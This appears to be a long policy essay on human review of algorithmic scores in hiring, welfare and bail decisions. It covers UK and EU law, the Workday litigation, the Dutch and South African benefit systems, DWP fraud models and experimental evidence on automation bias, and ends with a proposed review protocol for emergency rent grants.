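The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22 from February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that British companies can now automate important decisions for their own legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data.

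A company must tell people about a decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask, but only if the decision is solely automated. The Act defines such a decision as having "no meaningful human involvement". The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, add that anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, as a risk score does.

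The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* examined how employers were applying human review, using evidence from about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) adds that most employers had believed their tools only supported human decisions.

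A sincere employer could easily make this mistake. Karlan's hiring manager, Hallie, used her own judgement about the 15 applicants a filter had selected, but nobody assessed the other 235 or so, whom the filter had in effect rejected. Tech Times (2026) reports the ICO's view that the software is making the decision if a manager sees only its shortlist and lacks the time, information or authority to override it. A reviewer's involvement is meaningful only if they can change the outcome before it takes effect and do more than approve a list.

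Letting Hallie open all 250 applications might not be enough. In an hour, at a minute each, she could read 60 of them, and if she started at the top of the software's ranking, about 190 people would still lose their chance because of a low rank. The ICO also considers it unfair to review some candidates and not others at the same stage of hiring.

These findings come from a small group of employers and may not be typical. They also don't show how many good applicants the software turned away, since an automated rejection can be correct. But they are good evidence that employers' descriptions of their own tools are unreliable. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations it thought were probably breaking the rules, and they agreed to act on its recommendations.

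European regulators plan to test the same thing. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, has chosen automated recruitment for joint enforcement in 2027. Privacy Track, which sells compliance software, advises employers to check how often reviewers depart from a recommendation, whether they can see the underlying data, and whether they have time to disagree. If reviewers often depart from recommendations, that would show that they feel free to disagree, but not that they are right to do so.

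British employers have had to work from a draft of the detailed rules. The ICO consulted on its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), until 29 May 2026, and the guidance was still a draft in June. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator planned to publish a final version that summer. A code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

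### The power to override under the EU AI Act

The GDPR's restriction applies only when no person is meaningfully involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers more systems. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The National Law Review explains that this category may include tools for recruitment, performance evaluation, work allocation and discipline, even if a manager formally makes the final decision. An employer therefore can't avoid the duty by describing its tool as decision support.

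Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its output, assess it critically, and disregard, override or reverse it where appropriate. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Lawmakers have postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for employment and the other high-risk uses on the same list.

Article 14 mainly concerns what a reviewer is able to do. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied were free to override their tool and often did, but most performed worse than the tool. An institution could therefore meet the standard and get worse decisions, unless it also checked how the overrides turned out.

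### The vendor and the employer in *Mobley v. Workday*

In the United States, the question of whether a person or software makes a hiring decision has reached the courts through discrimination law. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for over a hundred jobs with such employers and was rejected each time. Tech Times reports that some rejections arrived less than an hour after he applied, including one at 1:50 in the morning. Probably nobody read his application at that hour, though the time of an email can't establish what the software did or why.

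Workday argues that its software evaluates qualifications and the employer makes the choice. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed a claim that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws". In May 2025, she let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020.

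A further ruling on 22 June 2026 allowed claims under California civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act to proceed. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes one allegation, that the tools used signs of disability such as gaps in work history. The rulings decide which claims Workday must answer, not whether its software discriminated against Mobley or anyone else.

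Workday and SCHUFA each supplied a score or ranking and said that their customers made the decisions. But under Article 22, a regulator asks whether a person was meaningfully involved, whereas in an American discrimination case, a rejection made for an unlawful reason is unlawful even if a careful manager approved it, and a fully automated rejection can be lawful.

Montgomery argues that human approval proves little in either case. A reviewer may see the recommendation but not the reasons for it, and may have too little time per application to refuse many recommendations. The company's records will show that a person approved each rejection, but not whether that person had any practical alternative. A reviewer who is later blamed becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure caused by the system's design.

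### Two welfare systems that left little room to disagree

Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the government had presented its risk-scoring system as an objective replacement for officials' discretion. The system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. Flagged families could rarely see their scores, so they had little chance of showing that the scores were wrong.

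People, including caseworkers and judges, took part at every stage of this process. But the tax authority read the law so strictly that parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. A caseworker who could see that a mother had made an honest mistake therefore had little power to help her. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Better training in reading risk scores would have done little for these families while the rules gave officials so little choice about the penalty.

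South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that new regulations in April 2022 limited applications to an online form and in many cases made the software's decision final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for income. It could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The databases were also out of date and full of errors, so an unemployed person could appear to have a job. People could appeal, but only online.

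The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that about 18.3 million people were eligible. If that estimate was right, fewer than a third of eligible people were getting the grant. Some of the others may not have applied, so the figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes.

In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and according to Gaffley the Supreme Court of Appeal is due to hear the case, so the ruling may not be final.

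A human reviewer would have had an easier job here than a bail judge, who has to predict a defendant's behaviour. An official could find out that a deposit was a loan by asking the applicant about it and looking at the next month's repayment. But that takes staff, and checking even one in ten of 10 million refusals would mean a million conversations.

### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

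Many governments have responded to such risks by requiring human oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposed laws, guidelines and other documents on the subject and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by automated means | 20 | An institution can add someone who approves everything |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override tools in ways that make decisions worse |
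| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents gives a precise definition, and people struggle to do what they suggest |

The documents in the last row suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with a tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the tool. Green doubts that this is enough. Judges can already disagree with their tools and often do so badly. In several experiments, explanations of a tool's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persists after people are trained and explicitly told to check the output. In London, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

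Green's larger objection is that oversight rules give false assurance. An agency can answer criticism of a poor tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then keep using the tool. He argues that if an agency doesn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

The rules can also shift blame to people lower in an organisation, which Rubel and colleagues might call agency laundering. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the people who chose a system with that record had more control over how often such mistakes happened.

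Green gives strong evidence against assuming that any human reviewer is a safeguard. The evidence that people can't oversee these tools at all is weaker, because many of the experiments gave participants little information that the tool lacked. Green notes that screeners in Allegheny County, who could look up a family's history themselves, caught many of their tool's errors.

There is also a good case for keeping the rules even if most reviewers are poor forecasters. Some mistakes are easy to see once somebody looks, like the background check that wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor when she applied for housing assistance. The rules also give people grounds for a complaint. Without Article 22, the French drivers would have had a much weaker case against automatic suspensions, and OQ would have had one less basis for demanding an explanation from SCHUFA. If lawmakers repealed the rules, many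 institutions would keep their software and drop the review.

The rules do the most harm when a token reviewer frees an institution from its other duties. A British employer that rejects applicants by software alone has to tell them so and let them contest the decision. If it pays someone to click "approve" on the software's rejections and the regulator accepts this as meaningful involvement, those duties no longer apply, and applicants are worse off than with no reviewer. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by giving people the same right to an explanation and a challenge whenever a score strongly influences a decision, even if a person approved it.

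Green doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight either. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that the kind of review they plan has worked in practice.

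## Procedures that keep a score as one input, and how well each is tested

To meet Green's demand, an agency would need a specific form of review to test. It could change what officials do before they see a score, how the score looks, what they have to write down, which cases they get and what they learn afterwards. Experimenters have tested some of these procedures in the laboratory but have compared few of them in working offices.

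### A first judgement before the score

An official can read the file and record an initial decision before opening the score and making a final one. This keeps the score from steering the official's attention during the first reading. The institution can also compare the two decisions to see how often the score changed a decision, which it can't learn from a signature on the final one.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this procedure and two other "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to keep people from accepting advice too quickly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that medicine and aviation already used similar methods, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In the 2021 experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated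 AI picked correctly for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

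The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, but overall accuracy was about the same, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which forcing designs reduce reliance on both correct and incorrect advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that a first judgement works better than a 30-second wait.

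*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment closer to a court's work, in which participants predicted risk either before seeing the AI's recommendation or with it in view. Those who predicted first came closer to the right overall amount of reliance, but they were not necessarily better at telling which recommendations were better than their own judgement. In another study, 373 people made psychiatric violence-risk decisions, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises the result, adds that the designs failed especially among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

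Staff may dislike the procedure even where it works, so a staff satisfaction survey would be a poor test of it. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the system most did worse when it was wrong. The child-protection teams in Douglas County used this procedure, but nobody compared them with teams that saw the score first.

### What to show with the score

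Coarse bands, such as low, medium and high, keep officials from reading meaning into tiny differences. In the university admissions trial, nearly half of the disagreements between two equally accurate models were by a single point. Bands would hide some of these differences and exaggerate others. If a university grouped its ten scores into five bands of two, a 5 and a 6 would look the same, but a 6 and a 7 would fall into different bands. Bands need plain numbers next to them, such as "of 100 people in this band, 20 missed court".

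The evidence that stating a score's uncertainty helps is weak. One version of the meal experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit across many experiments. The Douglas County teams never discussed the percentages displayed with their scores.

Explanations can increase overreliance on AI. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not these were correct. *AI Watchdog* describes five further studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

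That condition suggests that a screen showing a risk score should list the facts behind the score, with their sources, and leave the weights for the tool's auditors to check. If the screen links to the court record, a judge can check within a minute whether a defendant missed court on 3 March, but can't easily check whether a missed date deserves two points.

Judges may have little use for more elaborate explanations. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) showed eight judges "counterfactual" explanations of the PSA, which might state, for example, that a defendant's score would have been 2 instead of 4 without last year's missed hearing. After the first four judges, the researchers added an interactive presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them, but it didn't change how the judges decided. Eight judges are too few to settle much, but the reaction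 in the title is reasonable, since the defendant did miss the hearing and the judge has to deal with the defendant as they are.

A list of what the score leaves out could be more useful than an explanation of what it includes. The Douglas County caseworkers wrongly believed that a parent's criminal record raised the score. A line such as "not used: parents' criminal records, today's allegation" would have corrected them and shown them what they needed to find out. The people being scored could add what their records miss. These changes would be easy to make and there are good reasons for them, but they still need to be tested.

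### Reasons and limits while deciding

Many offices require a written reason only when an official overrides the tool, which makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Suppose a caseworker has 40 files a day and wants to override the score in eight of them. At five minutes per explanation, the overrides add 40 minutes of work, which a tired caseworker can avoid by accepting the scores.

Asking for reasons in every case removes this incentive but takes 200 minutes. A computer could instead choose a quarter of the files at random before the caseworker decides, and the caseworker would have to give reasons for those whatever the decision. This would take about 50 minutes, and overriding the score would take no more work than agreeing with it. It would also give auditors written reasons for some of the agreements, which otherwise leave no record of whether anyone thought about them.

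Little evidence supports requiring written reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* includes giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the designs that can reduce overreliance, but warns that too much friction can overload people and harm their performance. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the procedures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. Officials may also learn which phrases satisfy a supervisor and paste them in.

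An institution can also allow overrides only for listed kinds of new information. A court's list might include an error in the record, an event after the record ended, or a practical obstacle that makes the recommended condition useless. It would exclude facts the tool has already counted, such as an earlier conviction. Excluding them addresses the double counting that researchers found in New York City and in the laboratory.

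The list should name facts that have been shown to matter, because new information can still mislead. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, missing telephone numbers misled the less skilful bail judges, and these would count as new information because the tool didn't use them. The list also needs an "other" category, because nobody can anticipate every exceptional fact. A supervisor could read the cases in that category.

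Tschiatschek and colleagues show that reviewers can have a large effect on the overall result even when a cap lets them change only a small share of recommendations. For example, an employment office might assess 1,000 jobseekers for a training course and recommend 100, 50 of them women. Reviewers may change the recommendation for 2% of the jobseekers, or 20 people. If they replace ten women with ten men, they use all 20 changes, and the share of women on the course falls from 50% to 40%. An office that caps overrides therefore still has to check whom reviewers choose.

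### Sending people the cases where they help

In what researchers call *learning to defer*, a system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human reviewer. For a case with recorded facts *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the expected loss from the system's mistakes, *h*(*x*) the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes, and *k* the cost of a review. The system passes the case on if *h*(*x*) + *k* is less than *m*(*x*).

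In a hypothetical office with 1,000 cases, 800 are ordinary, and the tool gets 80% of them right. The other 200 involve people who have recently had a big change in their lives, and the tool gets only 55% of those right. Reviewers get 70% right in both groups. The tool alone gets 750 cases right, and the reviewers alone get 700. If the reviewers decide only the 200 and the tool decides the rest, the total is 780. The reviewers are less accurate than the tool overall, but they improve the result because they are more accurate on the cases they decide.

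To use the formula, the office has to know *h*(*x*), so it needs a record of how well its reviewers do on each kind of case. It can't learn this from cases the tool decides alone, so it has to keep sending reviewers a random sample of ordinary cases. The sample would also help them remember what an ordinary case looks like. Any case the tool decides alone falls under the legal rules on solely automated decisions.

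Rambachan's estimates for New York supported automating only the most extreme bail cases. This is a form of deferral, but no court in his study tried it.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) proposes the reverse arrangement, with judges' use of risk scores as a motivating example. A person decides every case, and the system shows its advice only when the advice is likely to help. This suits courts better because a judge still hears everyone. However, a judge who knows the rule may treat the absence of advice as a signal.

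### Using a score to order attention

Officials can also use a score to decide whom to look at first, without rejecting anyone. This is fairly harmless when the attention is welcome. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to find child-maintenance arrangements that may soon break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. A family flagged by mistake gets little more than an unnecessary call. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the time of 49 full-time staff.

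People who claim Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. A model picks out requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff reviews each of them before deciding whether to pay. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the staff see no risk rating and don't know that the model sent the case. The department also mixes control cases in among the ones the model picks.

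This *blind review* is an unusually strong way to keep a score from deciding a case, because staff can't defer to a number they never see. It also makes the tool easier to evaluate. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, describes how the department compares staff decisions on the model's referrals with their decisions on a random sample. The model was about three times as good as random selection at finding risky requests. Staff didn't know which cases the model had referred, so their trust in it can't explain this result, though they could still have misjudged which requests were fraudulent.

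Blind review wastes any information in the score that would have helped the reviewer, and it doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter from the department's top official, who said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Legitimate claimants whom the model flagged waited a median of one day longer for their money, a modest delay, although they had asked for the money early because they needed it.

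### When selection is itself a burden

DWP's 2026 trial of case selection could affect people much more. Since 2022, the department's staff have checked whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct, through Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is now testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims to review. Staff still make every decision about a person's benefit, so formally nobody is rejected by the score.

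But claimants chosen for a review must produce evidence within 14 days, sometimes including documents that are years old, or risk losing their benefit, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a Polish-language news report. It quotes Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, who says that most people will turn out to have received the right amount but will go through weeks of stress to prove it. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Stevens' *Risky business* reports that in a separate DWP process, claimants flagged as a high fraud risk had their benefits suspended for months.

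DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600, or 21%, found something incorrect, including underpayments. The other 906,000 or so imposed this burden and found nothing wrong. A minister told Parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024), so the figures don't show how well the new model works.

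A good model could reduce the burden. At a success rate of 20%, finding 200,000 incorrect claims takes a million reviews, 800,000 of them of correct claims. If a model doubled the rate to 40%, it would take half a million reviews, 300,000 of them of correct claims. This helps claimants only if the department does fewer reviews. The department has a reason to keep doing as many, since it says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion.

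A model can also pick the same people repeatedly because their circumstances keep looking risky. The Administrative Fairness Lab wants a limit of one review per person per year and better explanations of why people were chosen. It says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department says it must keep some of the new model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. Confidentiality may stop some fraud, but it leaves honest claimants unable to challenge their selection.

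### Feedback and audits

Officials can't learn which overrides were good unless someone tells them what happened. A court could send each judge a yearly list of released defendants, with the score, the judge's decision and the outcome. Feedback seems to have helped laboratory participants predict reoffending. Because of selective labels, however, the list would show only mistaken releases, and a judge who read it every year might become stricter for no good reason. Including the outcomes of similar people whom lenient colleagues released would partly correct this.

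An audit can measure the quality of each official's overrides, but it takes many cases. If 24 of a caseworker's 40 overrides turned out well, the success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 75%, so the office can't tell whether the caseworker does better than a coin toss. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 370 overrides. Audits of individuals therefore suit busy bail courts better than small welfare offices, which could pool overrides from all their staff and compare them by type instead.

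Audits by group are also needed because officials depart from scores more often for some people than for others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the tool in Virginia's sentencing records.

DWP's fairness assessment of the advances model shows how hard group audits are to interpret. It compares how often the model refers requests from each group with how often staff then reject the referred requests. Suppose that two groups each make 1,000 requests, and the model refers 100 from the first and 50 from the second. If staff reject 20% of the referred requests in both groups, they reject 20 from the first and 10 from the second, so the extra referrals found proportionately more fraud. If they reject only 10% in the first group and still 20% in the second, they reject 10 from each, and the first group has had twice as many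 checks for the same number of rejections.

The department found something like the first pattern for claimants who weren't UK nationals and the second for some age groups. It treated both as reasons to retrain the model. The second pattern is the clearer fault, but in the first, 80 honest people in one group still face a check, compared with 40 in the other. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could examine, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's equality questions.

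Secrecy also limits outside audits. The IMA, the UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens, looked into the model after complaints about possible discrimination by nationality. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it had found effective safeguards and that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. It relied partly on classified information, so the public cannot fully check these findings.

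### Planting wrong scores

The most direct way to test whether reviewers notice errors is to slip practice files with a wrong score or a wrong record into their normal workload and count how many they catch. The test must also include correct files that look odd, because a reviewer who rejects every score would catch all the wrong ones.

The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this test on real families. De-Arteaga and colleagues could learn from it only because the county had kept the data. A deliberate test should use invented people. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* shows how to write case files that also test for prejudice. Its participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the caller's race and religion,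 so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a black man to another.

Planted files take up time that real applicants need, and staff may resent them or become alert only when they suspect a test. Some tests will also be too easy. Reviewers who notice that a file records a burglary conviction at age two may still miss a wrong date that looks normal.

### Green's two stages

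Green proposes that an agency do much of this testing before it adopts a tool. In the first stage, the agency publishes a written justification for using the tool at all. Some uses are unacceptable however well people oversee them, and Green mentions police use of facial recognition as one that many scholars would ban. For other uses, the tool's role depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

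| Need for discretion | Trustworthiness of the tool | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mainly or only people, with the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
| High | Low | Only people |
| Low | High | Mainly or only the tool |
| High | High | Mainly or only people, with the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the tool are to work together, the agency must then show that this improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with lay people, then experiments with the officials who will use the tool, then monitoring once it is in use. The agency should assume that human oversight won't work until there is evidence that it does.

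In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Green suggests that cities follow a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could adapt the American procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and answer them.

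Even a careful trial may not predict what happens after adoption. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations after seeing them in more cases. A trial that shows scores in half of the cases would underestimate their effect once every case has one. The effect could also shrink over time, as it did in the western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. Varying the share of scored cases from judge to judge would help detect the first problem, and continued monitoring would help detect the second.

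A more basic objection is that Green puts the burden of proof on the tool and lets human decisions continue by default. If most judges in a court make worse release decisions than a simple score would produce, waiting for proof also harms people. Green replies that an agency can reject a tool and still reform its practice in other ways. That is true, but those reforms also need testing. Requiring the same evidence about the existing procedure would be more even-handed, and would let an elected council compare that procedure with the tool.

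### A protocol for emergency rent grants

Suppose a city gives grants to households behind on their rent. A score estimates each household's chance of losing its home within six months without a grant. After testing the procedures on practice files and getting the council's approval, the city could combine them as follows.

| Step | What the office does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order the queue | Puts high scores first, but a caseworker reads every application. A random 5% go to the front whatever their score. | Field: DWP's child-maintenance estimate, and its use of random control cases |
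| 2. Correct the record | Shows applicants the facts behind the score and asks what is missing. | Neither: researchers have tried related methods only on computer-generated people |
| 3. Judge first | Has the caseworker record a decision before seeing the score. | Laboratory, with mixed results; Douglas County used it without a comparison |
| 4. Show the score | Shows a band, its past eviction rate, the facts used and the facts missing, with no recommendation. | Field for a score without a recommendation, in the Colorado trial; neither for this display |
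| 5. Decide | Requires reasons in a random quarter of cases. Refusing a household in the highest band also takes a listed reason and a colleague's approval. | Field for an approval rule, from Allegheny County's records; neither for the list or the random quarter |
| 6. Plant errors | Adds invented files with wrong scores and counts catches and false alarms. | Field, but only from the accidental fault in Allegheny County |
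| 7. Follow up | Tells caseworkers what happened and audits decisions by group. | Laboratory for feedback; field for audits, which can find problems but haven't been shown to fix them |
| 8. Compare | Hides the score at step 4 for a random half of households. | Field: several trials have used this method |

One applicant is two months behind but has had the same job for six years. Her score puts her in the lowest band, in which 4 of 100 households lose their homes. At step 2 she adds that her employer halved her hours last week, and she attaches the letter. Before seeing the score, the caseworker decides to pay. The screen then shows the lowest band and lists "changes in the past month" among the missing facts, so the caseworker has a good reason to keep the decision.

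Six months later she still has her home. The office can't tell whether she kept it because of the grant, since 96% of the households in her band keep their homes anyway. But it can compare the two halves from step 8. If caseworkers who saw the score spent as much as those who didn't, and just as many of their households lost their homes, the office should stop showing caseworkers the score.
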